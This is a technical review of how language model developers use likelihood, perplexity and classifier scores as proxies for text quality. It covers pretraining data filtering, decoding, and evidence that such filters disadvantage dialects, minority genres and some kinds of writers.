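# Typicality mistaken for correctness in the training and oversight of language models

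## What likelihood measures, and what it does not

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to a very large body of human writing. The finished model can generate text by drawing one word after another according to its probabilities, and it can also score text that somebody else wrote. Scoring takes little computation and no human reader, so developers use these scores, or simpler counts of how common something is, to filter training documents, compare answers, pick a final answer from many samples and look for misbehaviour in models. In each case, they use a measure of how typical something is in place of a measure of how good, true or safe it is. This often works, but it fails for things that are rare but sound, and how often it fails varies considerably between uses.

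### Log-likelihood and perplexity

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text x of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur in it:

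p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A product of hundreds of numbers below one is inconveniently small, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, and usually divide it by the number of tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · ln p(x))

Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The product is 1/64, its natural logarithm is −4.16, the average is −1.04 nats per token, and the perplexity is 2.83. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, interprets perplexity as an effective number of choices. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking uniformly among ten tokens. Replacing one of the 0.25s with 0.01 more than doubles the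 sentence's perplexity, to 6.32. In a text of a hundred tokens, the same replacement would raise perplexity by only about 3 percent, so one unlikely token affects the score of a short text much more than that of a long one.

Short texts are also at a disadvantage because the first few tokens are hard to predict before the subject is clear. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when scoring very short stories written by language models. One story, the single word "Silence", scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 500. They fixed the problem by placing the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

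The score depends most on the reference model, the model that supplies the probabilities. Nik Khah and Bahreini scored the same stories with two versions of OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage of training. For stories written by one intermediate checkpoint, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.567 nats per token lower under the finished assistant than under the raw base model. The same text therefore had about 1.8 times the perplexity under the base model. A description of a document as "high-perplexity" is incomplete without the name of the reference model.

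Perplexity is also used to compare models. When models are scored on the same text, the one with lower perplexity predicts that text better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes this use of perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on one fixed set of the company's code and finds that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. A document filter instead uses one model to score different texts, and lower perplexity then means that a text is easier to predict, so perplexity's success in ranking models does not carry over to ranking documents.

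Perplexity has limits even for ranking models. Most current language models use the Transformer architecture. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if what they call a compact decoder-only Transformer predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model predicts wrongly. The proof does not show how often such sequences occur in practice.

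### The mode, the centre and the typical set

In ordinary speech, "typical" can mean the most common case, something in the middle of a group, or an unremarkable draw from some process. These may all be the same for a short answer to a simple question, but they differ for long texts. A biased coin shows how. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but 100 flips will usually give about 60 heads.

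If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips, called the mode, is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences. About 97 percent of runs contain between 50 and 70 heads, and the mode will almost certainly never occur.

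In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose average negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy, which is the expected value of that same quantity. For this coin the entropy is 0.673 nats per flip. A run with 60 heads has exactly that value. The run of a hundred heads has 0.511 and falls outside any narrow band around the entropy because it is too predictable. As sequences grow longer, the chance that a random draw lands in the typical set approaches one.

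The classical theorem covers processes whose statistics stay the same over time and for which one long run reveals the whole distribution. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) points out that most neural language models satisfy neither condition, and uses the typical set only as a guide to intuition. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) offers a generalisation of the theorem to the perplexity of text that models generate.

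The centre of a cluster depends on a distance between texts rather than a probability. To find it, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and averages the lists. The average may not match any possible case. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and heads is written as 1 and tails as 0, the average of many sequences of flips is about 0.6 in every position, but a real sequence contains only 1s and 0s. A text close to the centre resembles the others in its cluster, but a language model may still give it a low probability.

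Aboulalaâ notes that the mode is the correct choice under a rule that rewards only an exact match. That rule makes sense for a sum with one numerical answer, but it works poorly for a page of prose, because no two good writers would write the same page word for word.

### Likelihood as a stand-in for quality

The quality of a text, q(x), may mean good prose, a true answer or harmless behaviour, depending on the case. All the uses of likelihood rely on log p(x) as a stand-in for q(x), but how closely the two must agree depends on the use. A filter that discards the least probable documents works as long as most of those documents are bad. A program that searches for the most probable output needs the two to agree at the very top of the probability range, where there are few examples to check against.

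There is a good reason to expect some agreement. People mostly write words in a sensible order and spell them correctly, so a model that has fitted their writing well gives a low probability to scrambled sentences and to the debris of failed scans. Yet the quantity that the model estimates is a frequency. Aboulalaâ observes that an ungrammatical sequence has a small probability rather than a zero one, and concludes that high probability "means typical, not correct". Garbling is one cause of rarity among at least four:

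- The text is broken. A scanner has read "the" as "tlie", or a web page has spilled its menu into the middle of a paragraph.
- The text is in a minority form. In African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, "she be working" means that she works regularly. The sentence follows the grammar of AAL, but a model fitted mainly to Standard American English (SAE), the socially dominant variety, has seen few like it.
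- The text expresses a minority view, in standard spelling and grammar, on a question where most writers in the training data take the other side.
- The text is an unusual correct answer, such as a valid proof by a method that hardly anyone uses, or the right date where most sources repeat a wrong one.

In the four-token example above, the token with probability 0.01 could belong to any of these. It contributes −4.6 nats in every case, so identifying the cause requires information beyond that number. A second reference model, fitted to AAL, would distinguish the dialect sentence from the scanning error, but it would not help with the proof, which somebody has to check.

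A falsehood that many people repeat is also a probable string. Aboulalaâ traces this to the training objective, which contains no term that refers to the world. In a perfectly calibrated model, tokens given a probability of 0.7 come next 70 percent of the time. Such a model can still give high probability to false statements, because "this token comes next" and "this assertion is true" are different events. A model of frequencies has the least evidence about rare facts, and Aboulalaâ cites a theorem of Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

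### Quality and likelihood in generated text

The first careful measurements of how quality varies with likelihood date from 2019 and 2020 and concern GPT-2, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's. A common way to generate text at the time was to search for probable sequences. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and so comes closer to the most probable whole sequence. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) stated the assumption behind these methods, that the model gives higher probability to better text, and compared 5,000 generated passages per method with human writing. They computed perplexity under GPT-2 and counted the passages that ended in a loop of repeated phrases.

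| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search produced text far more probable than what people write. Much of it was a loop, since each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next. Unrestricted sampling produced text that was too improbable and drifted into incoherence. They introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95 percent. The perplexity of the resulting text is close to that of human text. They conjectured that people don't write the most probable text because they try not to state the obvious.

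In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to judge 100 GPT-2 sentences spread over a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with total log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers named the "likelihood trap". For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 copied the prompt.

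A hundred sentences is a small sample for locating a turning point, and the exact value is specific to one model and one length of text. It matters more that less than 0.5 percent of the model's probability lies beyond that point, so ordinary sampling hardly ever enters the trap, whereas a search for the most probable sentence leads directly into it. Zhang and colleagues also built a decoder that favoured probable sentences but stopped short of the turning point, and it still performed poorly compared with methods that work token by token.

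Meister and colleagues proposed that readers prefer text whose negative log-likelihood is near the model's entropy, and collected more than 3,000 annotated examples of stories and summaries to test the idea. Text within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than text outside that range. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the hypothesis word by word, and the resulting decoder produced less repetitive text than competing decoders. These results concern how natural a text seems, and most of the experiments did not test whether it was true.

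An experiment in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) comes closer to measuring correctness. It took 100 answers to each problem from Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, and used a larger language model to mark each one right or wrong. It then tested how well a cutoff on log-likelihood could reproduce those marks. Very improbable answers were mostly wrong, so raising a low cutoff helped. The gains levelled off above −2.5, and beyond −1.0 a stricter cutoff did worse because it rejected many correct but less probable answers. This decline differs from the likelihood trap because it can happen even if the most probable answers are no worse than the others. In this experiment, likelihood was more useful for ruling out very improbable answers than for picking the most probable ones.

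### Where the scores enter

Developers begin by pretraining a base model. They collect documents from the web, filter them for quality, in some cases using perplexity, and train the model to maximise the log-likelihood of the remaining text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, again by maximising likelihood. Raters then produce preference data by marking the better response in each of many pairs. A reward model trained on these choices gives each response a numerical score r, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to increase its scores. If raters favour familiar wording for its own sake, which is known as typicality bias, the reward model can learn the same bias. Some developers train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

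Likelihood enters reinforcement learning openly, through the KL penalty, which keeps the assistant close to a reference model. If β is the strength of the penalty and π_ref the reference model, the ideal result for a prompt x is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model. If one was ten times as likely as the other, it stays so, and the rarer response needs an extra reward of β · ln 10, about 2.3β, to become equally likely. The penalty thus favours typical responses even when the reward model scores them no higher than rarer ones.

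The most typical outputs do not necessarily earn the most reward. For a given prompt, ln π* equals ln π_ref plus r/β, minus a constant. Typical draws from the trained model have nearly the same ln π*, so among them, those with higher reward have lower probability under the reference model. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) establishes this trade-off for large samples of text, using the reward score to measure quality.

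Frequency matters again once a model is in use. Developers use model judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, and a judge may favour text that it can easily predict. In majority voting, a program samples many answers to one question and returns the most frequent one, which is an estimate of the mode. Monitoring of deployed systems may include anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, whether they come from an attack or from a user doing unusual work.

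## Filtering pretraining text by perplexity

Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot of the web every month. The February 2019 snapshot contained about 3 billion pages and 24 terabytes of plain text, including many menus, cookie warnings and lists of search keywords. That is too much for people to read, so developers use a program to separate usable pages from the rest. The classic program, described in *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), scores each page by its perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia.

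### How CCNet ranks a web page

The pipeline has four steps.

1. It deletes repeated paragraphs, which made up 70 percent of the text. To find them, it puts each paragraph in lower case, replaces the digits with a placeholder, strips punctuation and accents, and compares a short numerical code computed from the result.
2. It identifies the language of each page with a small classifier and drops the page if the classifier's score for the most probable language is 0.5 or lower.
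3. It splits the page into tokens and computes the perplexity of its paragraphs under a 5-gram model of Wikipedia in the same language. Wenzek and colleagues trained such models for 48 languages.
4. It sorts the pages of each language by perplexity and divides them into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail. The head has the lowest perplexity.

A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it, based on how often each run of tokens occurs in its training text. Most possible runs of five never occur, even in an encyclopedia, and raw counts would give them a probability of zero. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the method used here, takes a little probability from the runs that do occur and shares it among the rest, using shorter runs to decide how much each one gets. It also takes into account how many different words a token follows. "Francisco" is fairly common in English but nearly always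 comes after "San", so the method gives it little probability after an unfamiliar word. A 5-gram model is much cruder than a Transformer, but it is fast. The whole pipeline processed a snapshot in about nine hours on 5,000 processor cores.

The thirds are relative, so if a tenth of the pages in some language were broken and all landed in the tail, 70 percent of the tail would still be readable. Wenzek and colleagues set separate thresholds for each language because the Wikipedias differ so much in size. Their English model had about 45 times as much training text as their Gujarati one, and they attributed differences in the spread of perplexity to the amount of training text rather than to the quality of the pages.

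The ranking rewards resemblance to Wikipedia. Journalism and other carefully written pages ended up in the head, and keyword lists had high perplexity, as one would hope. But the tail also held sound text with an unusual vocabulary, such as blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. Poetry, which often avoids the expected word, and dialect sentences such as "she be working" should do badly for the same reason, though Wenzek and colleagues do not discuss either. (Neural models also have higher loss on AAL, and researchers have since audited whose pages quality filters remove.)

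Wenzek and colleagues did not delete anything based on the score, because some of the tail might be useful. Others did, including *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the web for pairs of translated sentences. It applied the same pipeline and kept only the pages with low perplexity.

To test the ranking, Wenzek and colleagues trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, on each third separately and scored them on analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway". For English the scores were 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail, and for Polish they were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. Questions about capital cities suit encyclopedic text, so some of the advantage may come from subject matter. Wikipedia was a useful reference for ranking pages, but it was not the best text to train on in another experiment, which trained BERT, an early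 Transformer, on roughly equal amounts of English text from the head and from Wikipedia. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model trained on the head scored 85.0 and the one trained on Wikipedia scored 82.8.

### The classifier used for GPT-3

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its language model of 2020, without computing a likelihood. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell two collections apart. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier looks only at how often each word occurs in a page, and it returns a score s between 0 and 1. A random draw then decides whether the page stays, with probability

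P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stays in the training data. A page with a score of 0.9 stays 42 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for a score of 0.5 and about 0.2 percent for a score of 0. OpenAI chose a random rule so that the data would still include some pages unlike the reference collections.

Both filters rest on the assumption that the reference collection is good and that good pages resemble it, but they define resemblance differently. A perplexity filter relies on p_ref(x), the probability of the page under a model of the reference text. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, would instead estimate

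s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_web(x) is the probability of the page under a model of the unfiltered web. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Suppose a page about crystallography uses terms that are rare in Wikipedia and rarer still on the web at large. The terms raise the page's perplexity, but they count in its favour with the classifier. Shuffling the words of a page has the opposite effect. It ruins the page's score under a 5-gram model, while GPT-3's classifier gives the same score as before because word counts ignore order. So the perplexity filter penalises whatever is rare in the reference collection, and the classifier penalises whatever is more common outside the collection than in it. Chatty, informal writing is likely to lose under both.

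Some researchers train the reference model for a perplexity filter on a random sample of the corpus they want to prune, rather than on curated text. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, point out that perplexity is then closer to an estimate of how difficult a document is than to a measure of how closely it resembles good text. A very easy document may just be repetitive, so there is no obvious reason to prefer documents with low perplexity.

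### Whether perplexity filtering improves models

The direct test is to compare a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. The main published experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are tiny by current standards.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested a CCNet-type filter. They used a 5-gram model of Wikipedia introductions to score pages from C4, a web corpus already cleaned with rules, and OSCAR, a noisier one. They then trained models of 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters on the pages with the lowest perplexity, repeating the text until each model had seen as many tokens as its unfiltered counterpart. The scores below are averages over 19 language tasks, and those for the unfiltered data have standard errors from five runs.

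| Corpus and model size | Unfiltered | Lowest 25% | Lowest 50% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, 2.8 billion | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 21.0 | 21.3 | not tested |
| C4, 4.2 billion | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| OSCAR, 2.8 billion | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 | not tested | not tested |
| OSCAR, 4.2 billion | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 | not tested | not tested |

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend filtering only noisy corpora, because filtering seemed to help at both sizes on OSCAR but only at the larger size on C4. The scores support this only weakly. The largest gain, 3.1 points, was on C4, the cleaner corpus, where the unfiltered runs also varied most. The filtered scores have no error estimates.

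The effect of filtering differed by task. Keeping the lowest 25 percent improved results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in all four comparisons. On C4 with the larger model, the score rose from 48.1 to 55.8. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the same filter lowered the score in all four, although two of the drops were small. The largest drop was from 47.9 to 43.4, on C4 with the smaller model. One would expect this pattern from a filter that selects for encyclopedic text, so the measured benefit depends partly on which tasks are averaged.

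In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested which part of the perplexity range is best to train on. They started from a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl that had already passed through rule-based filters, and kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of it from the bottom, middle or top of the range. They then trained models with 124 million parameters on each selection. The middle worked best and the bottom worst. When a 52-billion-parameter reference model computed the perplexities, training on the middle half gave a test perplexity 0.97 percent lower than training on everything, and the middle 30 percent did almost as well. A reference model trained on Wikipedia gave slightly better selections than one of the same size trained on Common Crawl.

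These gains are small, and the measure may favour selections from the middle of the range, because the test text came from the same unpruned corpus and the middle probably resembles that corpus more closely than either end does. When Marion and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on six language-understanding tasks, no pruning method was best on every task, and even random pruning improved some scores.

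Ankner and colleagues instead judged their models on 33 question-answering tasks. They used a reference model of only 125 million parameters to prune two corpora, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and legal text, and only about 16 percent of it comes from general web scrapes. Dolma is 81 percent Common Crawl. The researchers kept half of each corpus and trained models with 1 billion parameters. The scores are average accuracies, adjusted so that random guessing gives zero.

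| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

On both corpora, keeping the most predictable text was worse than not filtering. Keeping the middle half by perplexity worked best on Dolma but was slightly worse than not filtering on the Pile. The best setting for each corpus also improved models with 3 billion parameters, by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma, so the small reference model could select useful data for a much larger one.

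A change in subject matter may explain part of the result on the Pile. Choosing the high-perplexity half cut the shares of ArXiv papers, PubMed Central articles and GitHub code by at least two-thirds, and nearly doubled the shares of two web-page collections. Scientific and technical text was evidently easy to predict for a model trained on the Pile, which contains a lot of it, whereas the jargon of specialist forums was hard for CCNet's model, which was trained on Wikipedia. The benchmark mostly tested general knowledge, common sense and reading. On its symbolic problems, which include arithmetic and logic, the larger model's score fell from 4.88 to 2.91 after pruning. Ankner and colleagues recommend that future work test models on tasks related to the sources that pruning removes.

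They also found that test perplexity can be a misleading way to judge a filter. Pruning the Pile improved the smaller model's accuracy on the tasks but worsened its perplexity on held-out text from 7.83 to 8.51. Perplexity rose because pruning changed the mix of text in the training data but not in the held-out text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a related effect in training loss. Of the models they compared, the perplexity-filtered one had the lowest loss because the filter had removed the documents that were hard to predict.

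The results for low-perplexity text seem to conflict, since it helped in Muennighoff and colleagues' tests and hurt in the other two. Differences between the reference models probably explain much of this. A page that a model trained on Wikipedia predicts easily resembles an encyclopedia, while a page that a model trained on the web predicts easily may be a template that thousands of sites share. The reference model cannot be the whole explanation, because Marion and colleagues still got their best result from the middle of the perplexity range when theirs was trained on Wikipedia. The corpora, evaluation methods and model sizes also differed.

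One compromise is to remove both extremes, such as the 5 percent of documents with the lowest perplexity, where repetition and templates are common, and the 5 percent with the highest, where most of the garbled text should be. This uses likelihood only to detect failures at either end, not to judge the 90 percent in between. It still removes some sound but unusual pages, though far fewer than a rule that keeps only the lowest-perplexity documents. The experiments above removed a much larger share of the data, so they provide little evidence of how well such a mild filter works.

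### Choosing websites by their link to benchmark results

All of these filters rely on a guess about which likelihoods indicate useful text. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, estimate this relationship from data. They measured the loss of 90 public language models on pages from 9,841 websites and recorded each model's error rate on a benchmark. The method treats a website as good training material if models with low loss on it tend to do well on the benchmark.

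For website j, the score adds up comparisons between every pair of models k and l:

γ_j = Σ sign(y_k − y_l) · (rank_j(x_k,j) − rank_j(x_l,j))

Here y is a model's benchmark error and x_k,j is model k's loss on website j. The ranks order the models from lowest loss to highest. For three models with benchmark errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the sum is 8 if their losses on a website fall in the same order and −8 if they fall in the opposite order, counting each pair in both directions. Using ranks keeps one model with an extreme loss from dominating the result.

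The program then takes all the text from the highest-scoring website, moves on to the next highest, and stops when it has enough tokens. In most of their experiments, Thrush and colleagues then trained a fastText classifier to tell the chosen websites from the others, and used it to select individual pages. FastText is a fast program that classifies text using words and short word sequences.

The method uses perplexity only to compare models on the same text, so a page's absolute perplexity does not matter. A website can rank first even if every model has high loss on it, as long as better models have lower loss. A human curator would be unlikely to make the same selections. For ARC-Easy, the ten top-scoring websites included those of opticians, a children's hospital and a veterinary hospital.

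Such a correlation does not prove that training on a website improves a model. Strong models have lower loss on almost everything, and Thrush and colleagues found that a model's average loss across all the websites already predicted its benchmark rank well. The method therefore depends on fairly small differences between websites, and only training runs can test whether those differences matter.

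Thrush and colleagues first trained models with 160 million parameters and compared the selection methods on eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for no selection. The strongest competitor was a hand-designed classifier from DataComp-LM, a public testbed for data selection. Its average rank was also 3.75 with its standard English filter, which put it at a disadvantage on the four benchmarks in other languages. The rank improved to 1.375 when the researchers matched the language filter to each task by hand.

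They then announced a larger set of experiments in advance, so that they would have to report the outcome either way. These used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and an average of 22 benchmarks. Perplexity correlations beat the DataComp-LM classifier at filtering raw web text, and the advantage grew with model size. They brought no benefit when applied to text that DataComp-LM had already filtered heavily. This was somewhat predictable from the scores, which were nearly the same for all the remaining websites.

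### Filters in recent open pipelines

By 2024 classifiers had largely replaced perplexity as the main quality filter in open pipelines. DataComp-LM compared several methods, including perplexity filtering, and got its best models from a fastText classifier. According to Thrush and colleagues, the classifier's negative examples were Common Crawl pages, as with GPT-3. Its positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI models, and from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This filter compares text with helpful answers instead of an encyclopedia, but it still selects text for its resemblance to a chosen collection.

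Most of the pretraining text for OLMo 2, a later open model, came from the web pages that DataComp-LM had selected (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The report on its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a similar classifier, whose scores were used to choose which pages to drop and which to repeat during training.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a different kind of classifier. They had a large language model rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. The filter keeps pages with a predicted score of at least 3. It uses no reference collection, so a page in an unusual style can pass if its educational value earns it a high rating. Whether it does depends on the kinds of writing the large model tends to rate highly.

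Likelihood can still be used more narrowly, to detect damaged text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed works, many of them scanned from paper. They removed documents with very low log-likelihood under a model based only on how common each word is. This was meant to catch pages that the scanning software had misread, full of strings like "tlie", but it could also remove a text in heavy dialect spelling.

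## Whose writing the quality filters remove

A filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia or the popular press may also favour the kinds of people who write for them. This is hard to check because web pages rarely include information about their authors. Researchers have instead relied on school addresses, authors' descriptions of themselves and software that guesses a text's dialect, all of which are imperfect guides to authorship. Most of the filters they have tested this way are classifiers rather than perplexity scores.

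### High-school newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. Their version, which used an open copy of WebText, correctly distinguished reference text from unfiltered web pages 91.7 percent of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These newspapers are all the same kind of publication, and each school's address links it to local census data.

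The researchers could match 968 schools to education statistics, and they ran a regression on each school's average score. Schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, one extra point went with any of the following:

- a rise of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the county's population
- a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a college degree
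- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

These effects add up for a large school in a rich city, but all the features together explained only about 14 percent of the variance in scores between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, so not every kind of privilege went with a higher score.

The regression also cannot reliably show which features matter, because they overlap so much. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home values no longer had a significant effect. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect either, though the share of Asian students had a positive one. When they added the Republican vote share instead, neither home values nor rural location was significant. The result on race is also weak evidence about dialect, since students probably write most newspaper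 articles in SAE.

Subject matter had a much larger effect than location. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so some of the gap between schools may come from what their students write about.

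Small differences in score can still matter because of the rule OpenAI used to decide which pages to keep. The estimated gap between an entirely rural county and an entirely urban one is 7 points. Under OpenAI's rule, a page that scores 0.30 has a 0.8 percent chance of staying in the training data, and one that scores 0.37 has a 1.2 percent chance, which is almost 50 percent higher. This is only an illustration, because the rebuilt classifier's scores may not be on the same scale as the original's.

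### Comparing the scores with other measures of quality

Unequal scores would be easier to defend if the higher-scoring text were better. Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other measures of quality.

The filter gave scores to about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and the two distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With that many articles, the test would probably have detected any sizable difference, so the filter is of little use for separating reliable from unreliable news.

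They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was 0.12, so the marks account for about 1.4 percent of the variation in the scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to elicit personal stories.

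Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction, even though some of the prize-winning books came from a collection that supplied positive examples for the classifier.

None of these three tests contained menus, spam or other debris, and the filter may do its job of removing such material well. But the tests suggest that differences in score between readable texts mostly reflect subject and genre, and OpenAI's rule treats readable pages very differently depending on their scores.

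### Websites whose authors describe themselves

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used software to extract each site's topic, its location, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and the roles people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters. Four were classifiers like GPT-3's, each with a different reference collection, one was CCNet's perplexity score, one was a set of simple rules, and four were programs that detect English.

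Two of the filters used Wikipedia as their reference, one with a classifier and the other with perplexity, and they favoured different pages. The table shows which of 50 topics kept the largest share of their pages when only the top-scoring 10 percent of all pages were kept, and which lost the largest share when the bottom 10 percent were removed. A filter that ignored topic would keep 10 percent of each topic's pages in the first case and remove 10 percent in the second.

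| | Wikipedia classifier | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Most often in the top 10% | Research and universities (26%), film (25%), music (21%) | Law (24%), research and universities (20%), religion (19%) |
| Most often in the bottom 10% | Cleaning and repair services (22%), homes (20%), insurance and dental care (16%) | Fashion (24%), online shops (23%), industrial equipment (21%) |

Across the 50 topics, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.38. The perplexity score had a much higher correlation, 0.86, with one of the programs that detect English. Lucy and colleagues found that pages with low English scores often consisted of product names and specifications. These pages contain few complete sentences, which probably explains why they also have high perplexity. Some of them would be poor training text, but others came from photographers and artists whose work is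 mainly visual.

All ten filters favoured individuals over organisations. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, since organisations can afford editors. When set to keep the top 10 percent of pages, the perplexity filter kept 12 percent of individuals' pages and 9 percent of organisations' pages. With the GPT-3 type of classifier, the figures were 15 and 8 percent. Part of the reason is that organisations run most of the shops and product sites, but nearly all the filters still favoured individuals within most topics.

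The filters also treated occupations differently. The GPT-3-style classifier put 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents' pages in the bottom tenth, and 38 percent of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher under all five model-based quality filters, but the correlations were only between 0.17 and 0.23. Of these five filters, only perplexity correlated significantly with salary, at 0.21.

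Location mattered less than topic. With topic, length and several other features held constant, pages from Asia scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than pages from the Americas on the perplexity filter, but the gap on the Wikipedia classifier was only 0.01. Lucy and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

The study did not examine race or gender, because few people mention them on these pages and software could easily get them wrong. It also started from pages that had already passed a looser test for English, so it could not measure the effects on pages that failed that test.

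### Dialect and the C4 word list

The largest reported gap between dialects comes from C4, the rule-cleaned web corpus that Muennighoff and colleagues also used. One of its rules deletes any page containing a word on a list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or offensive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with a version made without this rule, using a statistical model to guess each document's dialect. The model, trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity, sorts text into four categories.

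| Most likely category of the document | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| AAL | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The word list also removed a great deal of harmless text. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31 percent were in groups with mainly sexual content. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation.

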